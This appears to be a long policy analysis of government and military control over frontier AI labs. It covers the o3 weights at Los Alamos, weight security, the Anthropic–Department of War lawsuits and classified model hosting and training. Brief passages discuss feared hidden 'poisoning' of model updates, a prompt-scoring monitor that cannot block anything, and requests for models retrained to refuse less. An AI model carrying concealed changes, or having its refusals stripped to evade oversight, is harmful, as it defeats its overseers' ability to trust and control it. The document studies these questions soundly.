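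Los Alamos has the chips and software needed to run a copy. Venado contains 2,560 Nvidia superchips, each of which joins an ordinary processor to an AI accelerator. The network has no connection to the internet, so OpenAI has no obvious way to switch the model off remotely. A contract could require the laboratory to delete its copy on request, but the laboratory's staff would have to do it. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War also involves what a developer can still see or change after delivery.

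Retraining can mean adjusting a finished model with extra examples or training a successor from scratch. Adjusting a model can take relatively few chips, and it might make the model better at weapons physics or stop it from refusing certain requests. Training a successor is far harder. The leading machine in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, while Venado has 2,560, or about 1.3% as many. If the chips were equally fast, a training run that took three months on the larger machine would take nearly 20 years on Venado.

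*A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), an August fact sheet from Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposes using the lab's experimental data, including data from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research". It says sustained investment would make this possible, so it is evidence that the lab wants to build such models, not that it already has one. Vox reported that two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, would debut in summer 2026, but in July NNSA (2026) expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. NNSA didn't give the number of chips, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap the machines would close.

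No public account reports that Los Alamos has changed o3's weights, with classified data or otherwise. If Los Alamos did, weapons scientists could be the first to use any new abilities that resulted, as intelligence officers may have been with an adapted version of Mythos.

The weights leave civilian hands only if a government can stop the developer from using its own copy. That did not happen with o3, which OpenAI kept selling after the delivery. To get that power, a government would need an order that the company had to obey, or physical control of every machine with a copy on it. It could instead make the weights much less useful by cutting off the company's supply of chips.

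### Why a copy ages

jhallard's argument that access to an existing model loses value can be put into rough numbers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

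If an agency receives a copy of the best model and leaves it unchanged while the time horizon of the best available model doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months the newest model's horizon will be 2^(*t*/*d*) times as long as the copy's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it will be about 3 times as long after six months, about 10 times after a year, and about 100 times after two years.

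The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the copy was as good as any public model on the day it arrived. It also assumes that nobody improves the copy by retraining it, building better software around it or giving it more computing time for each question. It relies on a measure that comes largely from software tasks, which may be a poor guide to work on plutonium. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were seven months, the gap after a year would be a factor of about 3.

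METR's own figures put the longest time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, just before OpenAI released o3, and at up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is a doubling every 4.2 months, or a factor of about 7 a year, although the later figure comes from newer and harder tasks. If Los Alamos still has only the weights from the briefcases, its model's time horizon is probably behind the longest by a factor of roughly 20. Vox mentions no newer delivery, but OpenAI may have made one.

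A model that is ten times behind can still do everything it could do on the day it arrived, so its usefulness doesn't fall tenfold. The gap matters more for some jobs than others. An old hacking model loses much of its value as defenders use newer models to find and repair flaws. An old copy could still help weapons scientists for years, because plutonium's behaviour doesn't change. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would also remain dangerous.

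As a model ages, the government's lead therefore shrinks more than the harm a copy can do. Ageing also gives the developer some leverage, because an agency that wants to keep up needs new models, which the company can refuse to deliver. For the same reason, a government that depends on a model may want power over the company in addition to a copy of the model.

### When protection becomes custody

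A foreign intelligence service could get a copy without anyone's agreement. In 2024 RAND defined five levels of security for model weights, according to the attackers that each should stop:

| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state services |
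| 5 | Top-priority operations by those same services |

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most labs at level 2 or 3. It estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and a very large investment, so companies have little incentive to try. Ratings like these go out of date quickly, and outsiders can't easily reproduce them, because a lab that described its defences in full would help attackers.

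Anthropic's two lapses over Mythos in spring 2026, the exposed drafts and the reported access through a contractor, suggest that at least one leading lab still struggled with much simpler threats. Neither lapse involved stolen weights, so they are only indirect evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights.

RAND also found that, without government help, labs may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites this as one reason the private sector might not be able to secure very powerful AI alone. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep AI civilian, because a lab that refuses all government help keeps its independence, but a foreign military could steal its best model and use it before the lab's customers can.

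Government help with a lab's security can start with warnings about particular attackers, tests of the lab's defences and background checks on staff. It can eventually extend to the kind of security used at Los Alamos, which has about 330 guards and a special programme to check the reliability of people in the most sensitive jobs. Even there, NNSA complained in its 2025 evaluation that Triad, the contractor that runs the site, had been slow to tell local officials about drones over the site and about an impaired security officer.

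Government protection becomes custody when the lab can no longer end the arrangement and keep working. The arrangement is a service, at level 1, if the company can dismiss government guards, move its weights to another data centre and continue training. It is at level 2 if officials choose the building and decide who gets a clearance, because they can then remove a researcher from a project without giving managers an order. It is at level 3 if the company's own engineers can't reach the weights until an official agrees, even if the parties call it security assistance in the contract.

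Until the lab and the government have a dispute, the most useful evidence of the level would be a contract clause on how the lab can leave, or proof that it keeps a working copy of its weights elsewhere. But RAND advised labs to keep their weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, because every extra copy is another target. If a lab followed this advice by putting its only copies in a government building, they would be better protected against theft, but the government could lock the lab out much more easily.

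OpenAI rates a 1 for custody of model weights. It chose to deliver o3 to a laboratory that works for NNSA, and it kept its own copy and the freedom to sell the model. The strongest argument for a 2 is that the government decides who can access the copy at Los Alamos, which is on a network that OpenAI can't switch off from outside. OpenAI as a whole would rate a 2 if officials set similar terms for the weights on its own and Microsoft's computers, but no public account of the Los Alamos agreement mentions such terms.

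## Anthropic against the Department of War

A lab can keep its own copy of a model, as OpenAI did with o3, and still take orders from a military about what to do with it. Outsiders can't tell whether it does while the two sides agree. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed. The Department demanded a contract term, Anthropic refused it, the government cut the company off, and Anthropic sued. The lawsuits put emails, memoranda and sworn statements on the public record, so this is probably the best-documented case of a frontier lab refusing a military's demand.

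Most of the agreed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote after both sides had submitted their evidence.

### Two refusals and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with its models, and Anthropic had already shortened that list for the military. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed the Department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. These permissions make it more plausible that the NSA had a separate agreement to use Mythos offensively, although the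 partner programme allowed only defensive use.

The military's version of the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon by itself. While both prohibitions were in force, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

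The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every Department contract for AI services.

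Under such a term, the law is the only limit on what the military does with a model, and in practice the Department's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons for different reasons. The company argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, an objection that only new law could remove. It also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which a better model could change.

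The Department also had a serious argument that elected officials and the officers under them are supposed to decide how a country fights, and that a supplier that can rule out a lawful operation has taken over part of that decision. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Department in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. For example, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer would understandably not want to call a supplier for permission during an operation.

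On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Department had other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department and every other agency. Hegseth said the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

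Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, two military suppliers that Anthropic's court filing lists as affiliates. Losing them as cloud providers would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing its Pentagon contracts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to order such a boycott.

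Agencies obeyed the president within days. NNSA, which oversees Los Alamos, told its teams to pause work that used Claude and issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. In early March the Department made two formal designations under separate laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of them, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could see and change

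Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. One of its main claims was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If that were true, the company would have had a practical veto as well as a formal one.

It was not true of the models the Department had installed. Judge Lin found the following undisputed:

- Anthropic delivers a model to the Department or to a main contractor, and after that it cannot access, alter or shut down the model.
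- An installed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one completely.
- Cloud companies and the Department test each new model before anyone uses it in operations, and the Department controls when to install it.
- Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.
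- Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts either.

The two prohibitions were therefore promises in a contract. If an officer had used Claude Gov to track large numbers of Americans, Anthropic would have had no direct way to notice, because the monitoring scores, which would have been the obvious evidence, stay with the customer. Anthropic might have learned of the tracking from a leak or an official who objected, and could then have complained, sued or stopped supplying new models.

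This makes it harder to explain why the Department was so determined to remove the clause. Officials could have broken it without Anthropic noticing, so presumably they either expected to comply with whatever they signed or cared about the precedent. Hegseth's complaint about a veto fits both explanations.

The government's argument changed as these facts came out. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, a second declaration discussed only the risk in model updates, and by summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a future version with hidden changes, which they called poisoning. This fear is more reasonable, because a network of billions of weights is hard to inspect and testers can miss behaviour that appears only in circumstances they didn't think to try. But the government conceded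 that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. Its remaining argument was that the Department could no longer trust Anthropic.

A developer also has influence through training, which a contract doesn't capture. Anthropic trains its models to follow a set of written principles, which affects what they will refuse to do, and Claude Gov includes some of this training. These refusals would remain even if a clause were deleted from the contract, because only someone who can retrain the model can remove them.

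### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue twice because the two designations rested on different statutes, and Congress required challenges under one of them to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

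| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A provision that Congress first passed in the 2011 defence authorisation act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Evidence of a risk | Nobody had given a concrete reason to expect sabotage | The Department had ample support, since Anthropic trains limits into Claude |
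| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | The Department gave prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| Outcome | Lin set aside the designation and the boycott, and barred agencies from enforcing the president's ban | The court left the designation in force |

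The rulings can both be right about the statutes, because the two laws are worded differently. The older law covers adversaries who might sabotage a military system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as referring to covert acts and hacks, and found that a company arguing openly over contract terms was doing neither. The 2018 law covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks fits those words more easily, especially if "manipulate" can describe something done openly.

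Whether it can is a main point of dispute. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The judges also interpreted the same incidents differently. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The incident that the government repeatedly cited before Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. According to Lin, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a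 remark to a software supplier, nobody had recorded why, and Amodei told the Department before the ban that the company had no objection.

The majority was right that whoever trains a model decides much of what it will refuse, and that a customer who keeps buying new versions keeps accepting those decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and Rao were already concerned about this at the hearing in May, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". But the same is true of every frontier lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. If that were enough to justify exclusion, the secretary could choose any of them to exclude. In Anthropic's case the majority could also point to the rejected term and the argument over the operation, but a future secretary could probably find something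 similar about any supplier that had ever disagreed with the Department.

The two rulings conflict on free speech because they give different reasons for decisions that the same secretary made in the same week. Lin cited Hegseth's post, which accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and noted that nobody at the Department had recorded any supply chain concern about Anthropic before the quarrel became public. The majority answered that a buyer may turn away a seller who rejects an essential term. Both motives may well have been present. Lin's evidence is stronger for the sweeping measures of 27 February, which went far beyond what any buyer would need, while the majority's explanation is more convincing for the narrower decision to keep Claude out of the Department's own systems.

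The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of lawsuits, describes the dissent as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The entry is probably missing the word "not", because that argument would support the ruling, which upheld the designation.

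On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier, temporary order was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

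For now, both rulings apply. The Department can refuse to buy Claude and can stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. It cannot punish them for using Claude elsewhere, and other agencies cannot enforce the president's ban.

### Who can give a lab an order

None of the judges had to decide whether the military can command a company. The law offers several ways to answer that, and they give different results.

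The simplest indicator is military command. Disobeying a lawful order is a crime for a soldier but normally not for a civilian executive, against whom a general has only the remedies in the contract. Anthropic was plainly outside the chain of command. Hegseth negotiated for months through an under secretary, set a deadline and threatened penalties, none of which a commander needs to do with a subordinate.

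One sentence in Hegseth's post sounded like an order, saying that Anthropic "will continue to provide the Department of War its services" for up to six months. The president also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. It never became clear whether the government could have enforced these demands, because Amodei had already offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

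A few technology executives are under military command for part of the year. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four, none of them from Anthropic, as lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil (then OpenAI's chief product officer), and Bob McGrew (formerly OpenAI's chief research officer). They were to advise the Army part-time and keep their civilian jobs.

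These commissions are weak evidence of military control, although having serving officers in a lab's management would normally be good evidence of it. The Army's authority over reservists covers their military duties and not their employer's business, so it can order a reservist on duty to write a report on drones but can't use the officer's rank to decide what OpenAI trains. The commissions could equally give companies influence over what the Army buys. They would be much stronger evidence of military control if an executive's military duties included work on the employer's own models, or if the executive's commanding officer also managed the employer's contracts.

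#### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts, comes closer to a power of command. A company must fill these "rated orders" before anyone else's. Deliberately refusing one is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. If the company complies, the Act protects it from lawsuits by other customers over the delay. For an executive who receives a valid rated order, this is level 3.

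The Act would be well suited to an order giving the Department more access to the existing Claude, ahead of banks and software companies, because Anthropic would be delivering the same product sooner.

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get the same model without the contract's restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules for rated orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. It is not clear whether Anthropic's usage policy counts as one of those terms. Anthropic could argue that it does. The government could answer that Congress didn't pass the Act to let suppliers set conditions on warfare, and that the rule refers to terms like price and payment.

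A third possible order would be to train a new version of Claude that doesn't refuse military tasks. This is the last rung of jhallard's ladder, where the state tells the lab what to make. Such an order would do the most to turn a lab into a military site, but it is also where the Act is weakest. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could argue that it has never made such a model. It could also argue that the government was compelling it to express values it rejects, although nobody knows whether a court would treat training a model as speech.

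The government never issued such an order to Anthropic. Judge Lin thought the threat of one undermined the case against the company, since Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger. The two ideas are less contradictory than they look, because a military that depends on a supplier has more reason to fear the supplier's refusals. But the remedies conflict, because forcing a company to supply its product and getting rid of that product can't both be necessary.

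#### Effective control

International law has its own test for when a state must answer for what a private body does. Courts use rules that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001. Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm running a prison. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

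The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force, and had helped to select their targets. The court held that even this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because responsibility required effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses happened. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice has kept the stricter one.

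Anthropic falls well short of the test in either article. Article 5 doesn't apply because selling software to an agency is not an exercise of governmental authority, though it might apply if a statute let a lab carry out cyberattacks on the state's behalf. Article 8 doesn't apply because buying a company's product is much less than the United States did for the contras, and even that support did not make the contras' conduct attributable to the United States.

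However, the test applies to single acts, so one act can meet it even if the company as a whole does not. If NSA officers told one of the Anthropic engineers reportedly working at the agency to adapt Mythos for breaking into a particular network, the United States would be responsible for that work but would still have no control over what Anthropic trained next.

The court also has a test for whether an organisation depends so completely on a state that it is really part of it. In its 2007 ruling on the genocide at Srebrenica, the court found that the Bosnian Serb forces were not in effect an arm of the government in Belgrade, partly because the two had disagreed over strategy, which showed that the Bosnian Serb leaders had some real independence. By that reasoning, Anthropic's open quarrel with the Pentagon is good evidence that the company is not part of the state.

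These tests set a high bar because they are used to assign legal blame. A defence ministry could influence every important decision at a lab without ever giving the kind of specific instruction that Article 8 requires. The lab would then not be under effective control, even though most people would call it a military site, so the test is better at confirming military direction than at ruling it out.

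### What a punished refusal teaches

There are two ways to read the dispute. The first is that Anthropic is not under military command, because it refused a direct demand from the head of the most powerful military in the world and is still in business, with the same managers and the same two prohibitions. No official took over any of its projects. By April the White House was discussing ways to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and the NSA was reportedly using it.

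On the second reading, the government's conduct was mainly a message to others. Judge Lin described it as an effort to make a public example of Anthropic. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Trade associations told the court of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

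The appeals ruling strengthened the second reading. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the ruling requires. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Cautious companies that are unsure what the ruling covers will avoid more than it requires.

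It's hard to say how much Anthropic's survival proves. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with worries. But the full set applied for less than five weeks before Lin's first order took effect, and only the narrower exclusion from the Department's own supply chain has stayed in force since. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue and valuation as proof that the company had suffered little, but Lin replied that the growth came after the court had suspended the measures. A smaller lab, or one with fewer commercial customers, might not have survived until the first hearing.

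Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in both courts and warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the dangers of AI. Their employers, which have the contracts, did not join those briefs.

Unlike a lab under military command, a lab that is only deterred can still refuse a demand, and might do so if the demand were bad enough, the courts more helpful or the administration different. Deterrence sometimes leads to the same result as command, however, and it leaves very little evidence. If a lab's managers drop a restriction because they remember what happened to Anthropic, no official has to ask them to, and outsiders see only a company updating its terms. The next informative event would be another frontier lab turning down a military demand. If none does for several years, either the Department has stopped making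 demands that labs object to or the labs are afraid to refuse, and outsiders will not be able to tell which from the contracts alone.

Anthropic rates a 1 for chain of command. Department of War officials made a demand, and the company's managers rejected it without losing control of the company or its models. The best case for a 2 is that Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions at the Department's request, and that the D.C. Circuit has since upheld a penalty for keeping the rest. Those facts would justify a 2 if the pressure had changed what Anthropic trains, but the concessions on record concern what customers may do with Claude. A valid order under the Defense Production Act to retrain the model would raise the rating to 3.

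## Classified work inside AI companies

Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War opened the Pentagon's classified work to rival AI companies. By September 2026, about 90% of that work had moved from Claude to other models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael also said that users of Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting software, now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

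Thousands of American companies and universities do some classified work, so doing it doesn't by itself show that a lab has become a military site. How far the secrecy extends into the lab's own research is more useful evidence.

### Getting a facility clearance

A facility clearance covers a company, not just a building. Under the federal rule that Jones quotes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a company cannot apply for its own. It needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance, and the sponsor must have classified work for the company to do. A lab's clearance therefore shows that a customer wanted its help with classified work, but not what the work was.

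The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, then vets the company. The requirements listed in a DCSA briefing (2025) include a real need for classified information, a base in the United States, a record of lawful conduct and acceptable senior managers. National Security Law Firm's *How Facility Security Clearance Actually Works* describes the vetting as a review of how the company is governed, including who owns it, who controls the votes and what the board can decide.

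Foreign ownership can stop the clearance process. A company declares its foreign interests on a standard form, and *Companies in Mitigation Process*, an archived page from the same agency, explains that the company is ineligible if foreign control over its management might harm classified contracts. It can often become eligible by accepting restrictions, the strictest of which require government-approved American citizens to vote the foreign owner's shares. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* suggests that founders who may want a clearance consider limiting foreign investors from the start. Because frontier labs raise enormous sums, some of them abroad, the clearance rules let the Department influence who owns a lab without buying shares or giving orders.

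The company's most senior manager and its security officer must also have personal clearances. Other directors can keep their seats without one if the board formally excludes them from classified information. An employee who needs to see a particular secret must have both a clearance and a reason to see it. Normally only American citizens can get a clearance, which rules out many AI researchers.

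The last requirement is an approved place to work. A cleared company can't keep classified material in its office until the government approves the storage and computers. The most sensitive intelligence has to stay in special rooms with controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping. A lab can avoid building these rooms by sending its staff to government sites.

The vetting of Anthropic took 18 months and ended with a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It's hard to say whether 18 months is slow, because the vetting agency publishes no standard processing time and, Jones reports, returns 67% of applications as incomplete.

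To keep its clearance, a lab must also report changes in its ownership, senior managers and foreign influence, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. If the agency objects, it can withdraw the clearance, which ends the lab's classified work but not its other business. A lab with mostly civilian customers could accept that, but one that depended on classified contracts would probably ask officials before choosing an investor or a chief executive, giving the government considerable control over the lab.

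### Who runs the models

A model can run on a classified network even if its developer never sees classified information. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains that Claude was put on classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the secure software and cloud computing. Anthropic supplied the model and could not see what users asked it.

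OpenAI describes a different arrangement. It reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, the day the government broke with Anthropic, and published parts of it the next day. The main terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) are:

- The Department may use the models for all lawful purposes.
- The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones.
- OpenAI runs its own safety filters and can update them.
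- OpenAI engineers with clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are involved.
- The NSA and the Department's other intelligence agencies need a separate agreement.

An update on 2 March added the exclusion of intelligence agencies and stronger wording against surveillance of Americans. Axios reported a day later that the two sides had agreed on new surveillance wording but had not formally signed it.

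If OpenAI's description is right, it has a better chance of noticing a forbidden use than Anthropic had, because its filters and some of its staff are inside the system. Outsiders can't confirm this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. Officials blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract, but the documents do confirm that the company's engineers will work inside the military and may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations around the world.

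On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. It added an eighth, Oracle, within hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026). The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. The companies supply different things:

| Company | What it supplies |
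|---|---|
| OpenAI | The models behind ChatGPT |
| Google | Gemini models |
| SpaceX | Grok models, through xAI, which it owns |
| Nvidia | AI models |
| Reflection | AI models, although it had released none by July |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing |
| Oracle | Cloud computing |

Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, also separates models from infrastructure for most of these companies. So one company may build a model, a second may run the computers, and a third, such as Palantir, may provide the software that officers use. Apart from OpenAI's account of its own system, the public knows very little about who operates each part. The Pentagon said some companies were still finalising their contracts, and did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay.

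Congress knew little more about the contracts. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Department had disclosed almost nothing about them except that they allowed lawful operational use. She requested the full terms and asked whether they were the same for all eight companies.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It directs them to adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, adapt commercial models where they can, and customise or build their own where security requires it. Officials had 90 days to plan high-security computing facilities and 120 days to begin exchanging data and models between agencies. A classified annex was due by 3 September.

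One provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that military missions depend on. A company also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published terms. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety filters, and a filter that blocks a request prevents a use. The Department may have approved the filters in advance and regard them as part of the product, it may have renegotiated the contract since June, or the two documents may conflict. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to temporary exceptions, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to give way in a dispute. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline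 Procurement* (2026) predicts that the government will turn these policies into contract requirements.

The same memorandum also supports the civilian-first premise. It orders agencies to speed up their purchasing to close "the capability gap" between the public and national security staff. A president would hardly need to give that order if ordinary intelligence officers already had better models than everyone else. An official who privately pays for Claude told Vincent that 20 minutes of work at home would take four hours on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. Neither the order nor the official's comparison rules out a small secret programme with much better tools.

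### Three depths of classified work

A contract for classified work can involve hosting, where a finished commercial model runs on a classified network; adaptation, where the lab makes a special variant for government users; or classified training, where the model is trained on classified data.

#### Hosting

A hosted model can answer questions about secret documents without being trained on them. German describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, using the example of an analyst asking how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a private library of documents that the analyst has permission to read and passes the relevant passages to the model with the question. The model writes an answer from those passages, and the system can then erase the exchange. The model's weights don't change, so the next user can't access the warship reports unless they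 are in that user's library too.

This also makes a hosted model replaceable. The Pentagon did not have to recover any secrets from Claude's weights when it moved most of its classified work off Claude. The move took about seven months, largely because other software relied on the model.

#### Adaptation

An adapted model has different weights, or at least different instructions and filters, from the one the public uses. Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil are examples. In September, TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* described ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok. Military products are not always secret. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT Mil for unclassified work.

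It matters who decided what to change in an adapted model. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that the Department proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract does not include it.

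Even by OpenAI's account, the Department asked the lab to make a model that refuses less. This is close to the last rung of jhallard's ladder, but it isn't an order, because the lab can turn it down. The final contract has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but officials blacked out its text. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing that section if the government allowed it.

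#### Classified training

Training a model on classified documents can store parts of them in its weights, and a user who finds the right prompt may be able to make the model repeat those parts. Nobody can reliably find and remove the weights that contain a particular secret. The government might therefore have to classify the whole model at the level of the most sensitive document it was trained on.

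It would also be awkward for the intelligence agencies, which limit each analyst to the secrets the job requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gave German the example of an Iraq specialist who could ask a model for the real names of secret agents in Asia. An agency could train a separate model for each group of users, but that would cost more and give each model less data to learn from.

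In March 2026, the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train models on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, cites a US defence official. Companies would bring a copy of a model to an approved secure data centre and train it there. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon intended to test first with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite pictures.

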